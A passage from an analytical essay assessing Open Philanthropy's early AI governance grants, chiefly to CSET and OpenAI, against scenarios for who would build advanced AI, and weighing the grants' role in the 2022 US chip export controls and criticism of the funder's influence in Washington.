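CSET put the last increase at $42 million, slightly more than the sum in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. It put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy's three grants average about $14.6 million a year over those seven years.

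Open Philanthropy thus committed 38% of the money after Matheny, whose leadership had been a major part of its case for funding CSET, had left. Staff may have reconsidered their support carefully, as they had said they would, but Good Ventures published only a short description of the August grant, which didn't mention his departure. There were good reasons to continue. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Murdick had been there from the beginning and knew both the data work and the intelligence agencies.

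The departure also served one of CSET's original goals, preparing people for important policy jobs. By the time of the renewal, other former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET to the White House to work on AI policy, which some critics considered a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

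Staff had therefore been right that Matheny mattered a great deal to CSET's founding, but the centre depended on him less than they had feared. It kept its main funder and continued publishing under Murdick for more than four years, though it stopped growing. In autumn 2025 Toner described it as a 50-person team, about the same size as in 2021.

### CSET in 2026

Toner took over from Murdick as interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). By August 2026 her title was executive director. She testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. In September CSET was looking for someone to lead its research on AI in national security.

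CSET now has more competition. Toner told ChinaTalk that one of CSET's founding goals was to show other think tanks a different way to work. She pointed to RAND's large programme on emerging technology, and to the translations and data graphics now published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. If CSET inspired these changes, it improved other organisations' advice as well as its own, though rising demand might have produced some of the changes anyway.

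Toner also said that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that they did not share the AI safety community's expectation of human-level AI in the near future. This probably helped CSET in Washington, where officials wanted help with AI that already existed. But it also meant that for its first six years CSET did little research on the kind of AI that had led Open Philanthropy to enter the field, even though Open Philanthropy had paid for CSET out of its budget for risks from advanced AI.

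That has begun to change. In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on what would happen if AI systems automated AI research, and published the report in January 2026. After a strategic review, Toner made the security and governance of the most advanced AI one of four priorities. The others were the technology sectors of the United States and China, the responsible use of AI in national security, and Project ATLAS, which uses language models to find trends in scientific research.

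In the same interview, Toner identified a limit to this approach. If automated AI researchers made ten years of progress in six months, the government would have no time to set up a commission, read its report and debate the findings. She thought slower and more uneven progress was more likely. A think tank can help most if progress is slow, or if it prepares officials before a sudden acceleration begins.

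Open Philanthropy is the only donor that CSET lists as having given more than $10 million in total. But neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears among the donors that CSET thanked for gifts in 2025. The centre may still have been spending the earlier grants, which were meant to last until 2025. It had appealed publicly for donations in December 2024.

Google's charitable arm and a donor named Craig Falls each gave at least $1 million in 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and three foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. If every listed donor gave the minimum for its band, the gifts would total about $2.4 million, a sixth of what Open Philanthropy had provided in an average year. The bands are wide, so the actual total could be several times higher.

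Apple, Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos are also among the new donors, and all three could gain or lose from policies that CSET studies. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, too little to matter much to a centre of this size, but losing a gift like Google's would be harder. Danzig also gave a small sum.

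## Where advanced AI would be built, and which grants depended on the answer

CSET's advice to officials would be most useful if governments ended up controlling advanced AI. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would be most useful if OpenAI built it, and MIRI's mathematics would be most useful if the builders were a small team that had studied that mathematics. No single forecast favours all of these grants. Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind between grants, or spread its money because it did not know who the builders would be. The question may also have had little to do with its choices.

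### Four pictures of the builders

In the small-group scenario, computers are already fast enough to run a very powerful AI system, and only the right design is missing. A dozen people with that design could build the system before outsiders knew they were close, and MIRI once hoped to be that group. Laws and treaties would come too late, so the outcome would depend on what the builders already understood about safety.

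Alternatively, ideas may spread within months, while money, computers and engineers remain scarce. A few well-funded companies would then build the most advanced systems. Much would depend on whether competition pushed them to cut corners, and on their internal choices, such as how long to test a system and whether to publish the research behind it.

States might also build advanced AI themselves, as the United States built the atomic bomb, or take over the companies' work once its military value became obvious. National security services would then make the main decisions, and the greatest danger might be a war between countries that each feared falling behind.

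Advanced AI might instead come from open academic science. Many researchers would each solve part of the problem and publish the result, so nobody would get far ahead. The profession's habits would matter more than any one laboratory's policy, and dangerous abilities would reach nearly everyone at about the same time.

A single event can fit several of these pictures. In 2012 a new way of training neural networks improved the best result in a leading image-recognition contest by 9.4 percentage points, when a gain of about 3 was typical. Three researchers at the University of Toronto did this with two graphics cards made for video games, which fits the small-group picture. They published the method, as academics do, and Google soon hired all three. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

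A company could build an AI system and a government could still decide who may use it, so advice to governments can be valuable even if no government ever trains its own model.

### What Open Philanthropy wrote, 2015 to 2017

In its 2015 survey, Open Philanthropy warned that progress towards very capable AI could be "surprisingly rapid" and leave society unprepared. It did not forecast who would make that progress.

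Karnofsky came closer to the question in May 2016, when he described two views of how AI research might advance. The first was that each intellectual task needs its own method, so a program that reads scientific papers well might work quite differently from one that designs good experiments. The second was that a few general methods work for almost every task. Karnofsky considered the question far from settled, though he thought deep learning had provided some evidence for the second view.

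If advanced AI needs hundreds of specialised insights, no team is likely to find them all, and progress will probably be gradual and widely shared. If it needs only two or three general ones, whoever has them first could move ahead suddenly. In his case for the cause, which Open Philanthropy published the same month, Karnofsky warned that a few conceptual breakthroughs might have very general uses, and that AI could then improve quickly and unexpectedly, making it harder for society to adapt.

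Karnofsky did not say that a small group would make the breakthroughs or be the first to exploit them, and he had taken MIRI's hope of doing so as a sign of poor judgement. His forecasting post lists six heavily funded laboratories started since 2010: DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, Vicarious and OpenAI. He also quoted a prominent researcher who thought that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the 1950s. Karnofsky used this evidence to argue that experts might underestimate the speed of progress. He did not predict which laboratory would build advanced AI first.

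Karnofsky's worry that regulation could drive research "underground or abroad" fits the small-group and open-science pictures somewhat better than the company one. Research is easiest to hide when it needs only clever people and ordinary computers. A company that needs a warehouse full of specialised chips cannot easily hide it, although it could build its next warehouse in another country. But this is an inference from a few words, and Karnofsky may just have had in mind a common objection to regulating any technology.

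Open Philanthropy's staff made their clearest statement about who would build advanced AI with the OpenAI grant in March 2017. They named OpenAI and DeepMind, and possibly Vicarious, as the industry groups worth getting close to, and the grant depended on this belief about companies.

Open Philanthropy wrote that such groups would matter especially if industry gained importance relative to universities, and it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years. It did not say that either condition would hold. It also wrote that much of its other work on AI was meant to build a field that could respond to many possible futures.

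In his 2017 talk, Dewey left open several possibilities for where advanced AI would be built. He described possible arms races "between governments or between companies" and wanted full-time strategists to work out what influential people should do in different scenarios. Asked whether the OpenAI grant was a bet on openness, he said it was not. He wanted strategists to examine the dangers of openness and of secrecy in detail before anyone chose between them.

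He also admitted that his team did not know how to build this field of strategists. Machine learning already had professors and students who could work on alignment, but Dewey could find no academic discipline whose members combined geopolitics, the history of technology and a working knowledge of AI. He called the team's work on strategy "scattered and experimental". It included talking to government groups, think tanks and companies, and making a few trial grants to see who would do productive work.

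According to GiveWell's transcript of a December 2017 event, Karnofsky told donors that industry was increasingly doing the best AI research and attracting the people who wanted to do it. He also said it would be very bad if North Korea were the first country to develop or deploy superhuman AI for science, giving this as an example of a dangerous owner rather than a forecast.

### From the Cold War comparison to Muehlhauser's guess

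In a February 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky pointed out that DeepMind's Go program had gone from beating no professional players to beating all of them within months. If an AI system improved as quickly at scientific research, he said, the result might resemble the start of the Cold War, when a couple of countries were far ahead in one branch of science and gained enormous power from it.

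He wanted to hire someone to study what would happen if AI sped up technological development in some countries before others, and what agreements they could prepare in advance. But he also thought that if transformative AI seemed close, the leading laboratories would quite likely be seen as the experts and governments would want their advice. On this view, companies do the research and countries compete over the results, which is a reason to fund both a place inside a laboratory and advice to governments.

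The case for funding CSET a year later was mostly about governments. Open Philanthropy's staff did not say whether they expected the United States, China or a private company to build the most advanced systems. The grant made sense as long as government decisions would matter, which is a much weaker assumption than that governments would build those systems themselves.

In March 2019, Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported that Muehlhauser avoided doomsday scenarios, partly because so much about AI was uncertain. In his 2020 account of the governance grants for Open Philanthropy, he left open which designs and abilities would make AI transformative. He described an unlikely case in which the United States and Russia used fairly limited AI systems to automate parts of nuclear command, and the systems helped to cause an unintended war. In that case, armed forces would make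 the important decisions, and the AI would not have to come from a leading laboratory.

It was not until 2021 that Muehlhauser published a short guess about who would make the important decisions about AI. He thought that if there was a critical period for AI before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected that technology and national security officials, especially in the United States and China, and leading AI companies with very large computing resources would make many of the most important decisions. He thought a few chip firms might matter too.

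He presented these as personal guesses and did not argue for them. His examples were Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He did not list OpenAI, though Microsoft had invested in it by then. The emphasis had moved from laboratories with the best researchers to companies with the most computers. He made this guess two years after the last grant of the period, so it cannot explain any of the grants.

### When computing power became an argument

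People now often attribute the dominance of a few companies to the cost of computing. Two pieces of research that did much to publicize this argument appeared late in the period or after it.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated in May 2018 that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, about the traditional pace for computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. The remaining factor of about 43,000 had to come from using more chips, running them for longer and designing chips specially for AI. Most of these cost money, which gives large companies an advantage if more computing produces better AI.

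The scaling-law papers of 2020 gave much stronger evidence that it does. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error, measured by a quantity called loss, fell smoothly as they used more computing, provided that they chose the size of the model well. Their formula can be written

$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05},$$

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. A company could estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it, but only a rich company could afford to find out what else the model could do.

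All 19 grants on Muehlhauser's governance list for 2016 to 2019 came before the scaling-law papers, so those papers cannot explain them. Eleven of the grants, worth $35.3 million and including the OpenAI grant, also came before *AI and Compute*, so it cannot explain those either. Seven, worth $73.2 million, came after it. Dafoe's 2018 grant could have come before or after, because the list gives only its year.

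CSET accounts for most of the later money. *AI and Compute* could have influenced that grant, since it appeared eight months before the January 2019 award. Staff listed computing among the subjects CSET might advise on, but did not argue that the price of computing would concentrate AI in a few companies, or that governments could control AI by controlling chips. CSET's research on chips later helped develop this argument, but its findings came too late to be a reason for founding the center.

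Before 2018, Open Philanthropy had considered computing mainly as a guide to when advanced AI might arrive. In 2016 Karnofsky looked at estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of the brain. He concluded that they might already do so, but that this was of very little use in predicting when AI would reach human abilities. If anything, this view supports the small-group scenario. If enough computing is already affordable, the main thing missing is better ideas, and a small team might find them.

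Karnofsky gave the subject more weight in the 80,000 Hours interview, three months before *AI and Compute*. He wanted someone to estimate when computers could run AI comparable to the brain of a mouse, a monkey and finally a human, and said that nobody had the job of studying such questions. He did not raise the closely related question of who could afford the first human-scale system, although he noted that OpenAI relied heavily on large experiments and was much more expensive to run than a group that only studied safety.

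These dates should be treated with caution because Karnofsky could have heard an early version of the argument well before OpenAI published it. Amodei was among his main technical advisers and lived in his house in 2017. But the written case for the OpenAI grant stresses research talent and does not mention computing, and the reasons staff gave should count for more than an inference from a friendship.

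### Which grants needed which picture

The table below compares the main grants under each view of where advanced AI would be built. The entries are rough judgements based on how each grant was supposed to work. Open Philanthropy never published such a comparison. The table includes some technical grants because they competed for the same budget, although Muehlhauser left them off his governance list.

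| Grant | Small group | A few companies | States | Open science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, $6.9m | Gains most, if the group uses its results | Loses, unless a company adopts them | Loses | Keeps some value as published mathematics |
| OpenAI, $30m | Loses, unless OpenAI is the group | Gains most, if OpenAI stays among the leaders | Loses as officials take over | Loses, since no laboratory leads |
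| Dafoe's work at Yale and Oxford, $0.7m | Loses | Gains | Gains | Keeps some value |
| CSET, $55m | Loses | Gains, if governments oversee companies | Gains most | Loses, since open research is hard to control |
| Danzig's outreach, $0.7m | Loses | Keeps some value | Gains most | Keeps some value |
| Hanson's scenario, $0.3m | Loses | Loses if one company dominates | Loses if one state dominates | Gains most |
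| First class of AI Fellows, $1.2m | Loses | Gains, if companies hire them | Keeps some value | Gains most |
| 80,000 Hours, $6.4m | Keeps a little value | Keeps some value | Keeps some value | Keeps some value |

The grants would have helped least in the small-group scenario. Nearly every grant except MIRI's depended on institutions having time to react, and a secret project might not give them any. Even MIRI's grants would have helped only if the group knew and trusted MIRI's work. A funder confident in this scenario would have struggled to justify the other grants.

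The grants to CSET and Dafoe's programme depended less on where advanced AI would be built than they appear to. Governments can regulate companies, buy from them or restrict what they sell, so good advice could help whether companies or states built it. The AI Fellows were also a fairly safe choice even if academics did not build the final system, because companies recruit from universities and a student who learned to make AI reliable could take that knowledge into a company laboratory.

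OpenAI was a much narrower bet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grant was worth 100 units if a few companies built advanced AI and 10 units otherwise, while spending the same money on training was worth 40 units in every picture. If p is the probability of the company picture, the OpenAI grant is better when

$$100p + 10(1-p) > 40,$$

so p must be greater than one third. But OpenAI also had to be one of the companies that mattered. If there was only an even chance of that, the grant's value in the company picture falls to (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) = 55 units, and p must now exceed two thirds. Believing in companies was not enough, because the funder also had to pick the right one.

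In practice, Open Philanthropy could not have spent $30 million on training people for this field in 2017. That was more than four times Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016. Had Open Philanthropy not made the OpenAI grant, it would probably have saved much of the money for later or spent it on another cause.

### Whether beliefs about builders decided the allocation

Open Philanthropy's beliefs about who would build advanced AI led it to fund an industry laboratory, and it chose OpenAI because its money could make a difference there. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that industry laboratories were "incredibly important" but that Open Philanthropy's money could make little difference to most of them. OpenAI was the exception because it was a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy "jumped at the opportunity". He had told donors in December 2017 that a philanthropist usually has little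 to offer a company like Google. Even if his staff had been certain that DeepMind would build advanced AI first, they would probably still have funded OpenAI.

The change from OpenAI to CSET is harder to explain by beliefs about who would build advanced AI. The two received 78% of the $108.9 million on Muehlhauser's list, and CSET's grant was the larger. Open Philanthropy published nothing to show that it had come to expect more from states and less from companies, and in 2018 Karnofsky still thought frontier laboratories were likely to be the experts whom others consulted. A simpler explanation is that Matheny left his government post in 2018, and staff saw a chance they did not expect to come again soon.

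Open Philanthropy worked this way in other causes too. According to GiveWell's transcript, Karnofsky said that the choice of person was "integral to everything we do" and could affect which causes the organisation entered. On science policy, his staff wrote up what they wanted to fund and called people who might know someone to do it, but they found no one and made no grants. With AI, they were willing to keep searching for the right person because they considered the cause so important.

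Open Philanthropy's budgets were similarly loose. Karnofsky had written that he could not say whether a given cause would receive more or less in 2017 than in 2016, because he did not know what opportunities staff would find. He guessed that AI, biosecurity, criminal justice and farm animal welfare would together receive $70 million to $90 million. He later reported about $95 million, nearly a third of which went to OpenAI, so one opportunity could change the balance of a year's spending.

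The smaller grants provide little evidence of a theory about who would build advanced AI either. Open Philanthropy's short account of the UCLA grant does not mention who might build it. The purpose of Dafoe's first grant, as stated in Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, suggests an interest in relations between countries, but one can study those relations without expecting a country to build the technology. Hanson's grant paid for work on a scenario that staff did not necessarily think was the most likely.

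The strategy also deliberately allowed for uncertainty. In his 2016 case for the cause, published by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky said he preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that required precise predictions. He repeated this view in 2018, saying his organisation should not claim to know how people would design advanced AI. Training and general research fit this preference well. Staff argued that the OpenAI partnership did too, but its usefulness depended on OpenAI remaining important and continuing to listen.

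Staff may have had firmer views about who would build advanced AI than they published. They wrote that explaining all their thinking on the OpenAI grant would be "prohibitively difficult", and Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that they did not try to explain all the reasons for each grant. So their silence about states in 2019 does not prove that they had no forecast. But several documents show that people and opportunities affected the size of grants, whereas the OpenAI grant is the only large one whose published case depends on a view about which organisations would lead.

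This was a reasonable way to start work in a field with few people in it. But Open Philanthropy could have given each picture a rough probability and compared the grants against these estimates. That would have taken little effort and shown how much of the money depended on OpenAI remaining both important and willing to listen. Staff could then have revised the probabilities when *AI and Compute* appeared.

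### The builders in December 2026

The scenario in which companies build advanced AI fits best so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Open Philanthropy named two of these three leaders, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, in 2017, before Anthropic existed. Anthropic began as a small group that left OpenAI, but it had to raise a lot of money and buy a lot of computing power, and so became another well-funded company.

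The American government has not taken over these companies, but it has a growing say over who can use their models and when. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This arrangement is close to the mixture of companies and states that Karnofsky described in 2018, and it makes advice to governments more valuable than a simple forecast of "companies" would suggest.

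The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the American leaders. They preserve part of the open-science picture, though companies rather than universities build most of them. American export controls are meant to widen the gap by limiting China's access to computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, even those outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported the same month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely lost access to that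 computing power. Controls like these would do little to stop a small group that needed only a good idea and ordinary computers.

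## What the grants achieved, and the dispute over a private funder's influence

American export controls on chips are the most important result credited to Open Philanthropy's early governance grants, and some critics consider them the grants' clearest harm. Both claims are hard to check, partly because Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for making grants much more often than it reported their results.

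Karnofsky wrote that staff had completed an internal review of the AI grants in 2017, covering their impact and what to expect from them in future. He planned more reviews for 2018 and said Open Philanthropy might publish summaries. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen looked back on the early AI work and explained the strategy, but gave no findings from the review.

Karnofsky reported "hints of impact" in other causes. All 25 of the largest American grocers had made pledges in response to animal welfare campaigns that Open Philanthropy had probably sped up. A criminal justice grantee had helped pass an Illinois law that a state council expected to reduce the prison population by 4,000. He listed nothing similar for AI, and most of the grants were less than two or three years old.

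Waiting longer helps less in evaluating AI grants than prison grants, because a state can count its prisoners, but nobody can observe whether a grant cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%. An evaluator of AI grants has to look at more immediate effects, such as a rule officials adopted or a job someone got, and then ask whether those effects would have happened without the grant and whether they made the world safer.

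### Chip research and the controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced rules that stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*). The rules also restricted sales of the equipment used to make advanced chips. The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials to reconstruct how the policy came about. The table lists the main steps.

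| Date | Step | Connection to CSET |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Trump administration bars the Chinese company Huawei from buying American technology without a licence | None apparent |
| 2020 | It extends the ban to goods made abroad with American technology | None apparent |
| About 2020 | Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan call for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | All three worked at CSET |
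| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI recommends export controls to Congress | Matheny, CSET's director, was a commissioner |
| 2021 | Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and Matheny join the Biden administration | All four came from CSET |
| Early 2022 | Biden approves the controls | Former CSET staff had helped to write the plan |

Gregory Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. Their agreement was not fully independent, because Matheny belonged to both. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. It is therefore fairly certain that people from CSET helped design the controls and get them through the government.

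It is much less certain that the United States needed CSET to impose controls. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, said the first Trump administration had already shown that the government had the legal tools. Biden's team was told to work on controls for chipmaking equipment during the transition, before most of them had started their jobs. Biden wanted narrow controls, but he was more aggressive about economic competition with China in general, telling his staff to "go for the jugular". Members of both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and Republicans asked for more.

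CSET's former staff probably made more difference to the controls on AI chips, which extended the original plan to control equipment. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled that a small group had arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI. The scaling-law research and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, both from 2020, had persuaded him. Few others in government cared about AI then, because they were busy with COVID, Afghanistan and later Ukraine.

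Buchanan was proud that the group acted before ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted rules in place before Chinese companies could buy it. If the group had waited until after ChatGPT, more officials would have seen the case for controls, but Nvidia would have had more money at stake and more reason to fight the rules.

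Bringing a policy forward by a year can be a large result even if the policy was almost inevitable. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there was a 70% chance that, without CSET, the same controls would have come a year later, and a 30% chance that they would not have come in the first three years. CSET would then have added (0.7 × 12) + (0.3 × 36) = 19.2 months of controls in expectation over those three years. If the chance that the controls would have come a year later was 95%, and the chance that they would not have come in that period was 5%, CSET would still have added (0.95 × 12) + (0.05 × 36) = 13.2 months.

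The grant deserves less credit for the controls than Matheny and Buchanan do. Matheny had already run an intelligence research agency and Buchanan already taught at Georgetown, so both might have reached the White House without CSET. They could also have read the scaling-law paper anywhere. Open Philanthropy's money gave them colleagues who knew the chip supply chain and about two years to work out the details before they took office. Buchanan thought getting the government to act was much harder than the theory. Most likely, the grant helped the controls come sooner and cover more but was not the reason the United States had them.

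Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, seems to count the chip and equipment controls as a success. In a later forum comment, which he described as his personal view, he listed them among the most concrete examples of progress on the worst risks from AI and credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes.

### People who moved into government and laboratories

Staff moves into government are easier to document than the effect those staff had there. By 2021, CSET had placed former staff in the White House and Congress, and could point to citations of its work by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service. It also listed citations by the National Security Commission on AI, which are weaker evidence because Matheny sat on the commission. A citation shows that someone found a report useful, but not that the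 report changed a decision.

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at his discretion. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that he told colleagues that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an upcoming executive action. He was describing RAND's success to its own staff, so the remark is better evidence that RAND took part than that it was decisive.

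Chhabra went from the National Security Council to Anthropic, where he became head of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. His career shows why "alumni in government" is a poor final measure of what the grants achieved, since the same person can use their knowledge to help officials for a few years and then to help a company that wants to influence them.

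Fewer people went through the Oxford programme, but some of them later held important jobs. Carrick Flynn, once its assistant director, moved to CSET and wrote a brief on AI export controls in February 2020. Toner went on to CSET and OpenAI's board, and Markus Anderljung helped draft the European Union's code of practice.

Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy before her time with Dafoe's programme, so she would probably have found another way into AI policy. Anderljung's case is stronger evidence of the programme's effect, because he helped draft the code while GovAI employed him. But the European Union would have found someone else to help, so the programme's effect is the difference between his draft and what that person would have written.

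Later fellowships raise the same difficulty. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who completed Horizon's programme, which places technology specialists in government and think tanks, stayed in policy or public service. The record is impressive, but people apply because they want such careers. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show what the fellowship added.

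### Whether the money bought too much influence

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the best-known attack on Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy. Bordelon wrote mostly about Horizon, whose founders had started its fellowship while they were consultants to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows.

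By the time of the article, Horizon fellows worked for the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, with AI legislation. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Others were at the Pentagon, the State Department, RAND and CSET.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought this network would draw Congress away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also expected licences to protect the companies that could afford to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress has a short attention span for technology. If Congress acts only once, a law about remote dangers could displace one about present harms.

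RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, and that it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing Horizon's fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Bordelon found a 2022 document that weakens this reply a little. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that applicants need not hold any particular worldview.

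The critics mostly described what they feared Congress would do, and did not name any bill on present harms that Congress had dropped. The network's advantage also proved fragile. By the following year, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying hard against strict rules. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent before he supported it.

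But Raji was right that the funder's priorities differed from hers in more than emphasis. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that they often found proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive" and were usually sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. People who want stronger laws on bias and privacy have good reason to worry when a funder with these views pays for much of the expert advice in Washington.

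David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, a complaint that holds whichever risks matter more. A Senate aide might hear similar advice from a Horizon fellow, a RAND analyst, CSET and the Center for a New American Security, and take it for four independent opinions. All four organisations had received money from Open Philanthropy. CSET's spokesperson said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its results. Both statements may be true, but a funder can shape debate by choosing which independent people to support.

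Bordelon's most awkward example involved Jeff Alstott of RAND, who shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers in April 2023. Alstott asked another group of recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final. Advisers often circulate drafts privately, but this makes it hard for potential opponents to respond in time.

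The suspicion of a financial motive has less support. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board, though he held no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from the investment back into his philanthropy. Levine argued that licences would burden the largest companies and leave smaller ones free to build less dangerous systems. This is true of companies that want to stay small, but a licence requirement could still stop a small company from growing into a rival. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licences that June because they looked "like picking winners", which fits badly with the idea that the network simply served Anthropic.

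Most of this dispute concerns grants Open Philanthropy made after 2019. The early governance grants most relevant to it are CSET's and the smaller ones to the Center for a New American Security. Supporters and critics agreed that such groups gained influence easily because Washington had too few technology experts of its own. Zwetsloot said he hoped the government would one day have enough permanent specialists to make fellowships like his unnecessary. Until then, an office that refuses a fellow may have to rely on company lobbyists.

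### Rivalry with China

A different criticism is that Open Philanthropy's grants worsened the arms race it feared. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) presents longtermists as key players in the decision to restrict chips, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) claims that CSET seemed to have "carefully directed" the controls. The evidence includes reports and testimony in which CSET staff asked for such controls before they joined the government.

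That evidence shows what the staff wanted, but others wanted the same thing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed the plan, and the president approved it. Buchanan also argued that the controls made sense even without a belief in human-level AI, since the same chips could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. If he is right, ordinary security officials had enough reason to support the controls, and the policy can be explained without a longtermist conspiracy.

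Still, the policy is in tension with Open Philanthropy's case for CSET. On the 2019 grant page, its staff warned that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse", referring to accidents, arms races and first strikes. Three years later, a few weeks before the controls appeared, Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team, described his own view as "maximalist" and wished the government had done more and acted sooner.

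In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI" over authoritarian countries. This does not strictly contradict the grant page, because a country can seek a lead without seeking it single-mindedly. A lead could also make AI safer by leaving more time for testing. But the organisation's leaders were now emphasising the need to protect a lead, whereas its staff in 2019 had presented the pursuit of superiority mainly as a danger.

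How much safety a lead provides depends on what people do with it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls only gained time, and the country would get "zero points" if it wasted that time. He mostly wanted to use it to bring new AI models into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He feared repeating the history of the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used better in the Second. He accepted that agencies that make life-and-death decisions should move somewhat more slowly than a start-up. But Danzig had warned about this kind of pressure to adopt a technology because a rival might do so first.

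Some CSET staff recommended both competition and cooperation with China. In March 2021 Khan asked the Senate for export controls so that democracies would lead in advanced chips, but he also recommended finding ways to work with China to build confidence and avoid "races to the bottom". The government adopted the controls much more fully than it pursued the cooperation. Funders of policy advice should expect officials to prefer the parts that serve their existing goals.

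According to The Wire China, the controls began a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Gina Raimondo, who as commerce secretary had pressed allies to join the controls, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". Other former officials thought the policy was working and that relaxing it was a mistake. In August 2025 the second Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain weaker AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China policy under both Trump and Biden, said this gave China a way around its biggest constraint in AI.

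By April 2026 the old agreement between the parties had broken down. Esposito and Sergi (2026) described a standoff among Congress, the White House and the chip industry over how far to restrict sales. This makes the long-term effect of the 2022 controls even harder to judge. They may have slowed Chinese AI and given the United States more time, or hardened the rivalry and encouraged China to make its own chips, or both. Open Philanthropy can fairly claim that its grant influenced an important policy, but nobody has shown that the policy reduced the risk of catastrophe.

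### Research instead of advocacy

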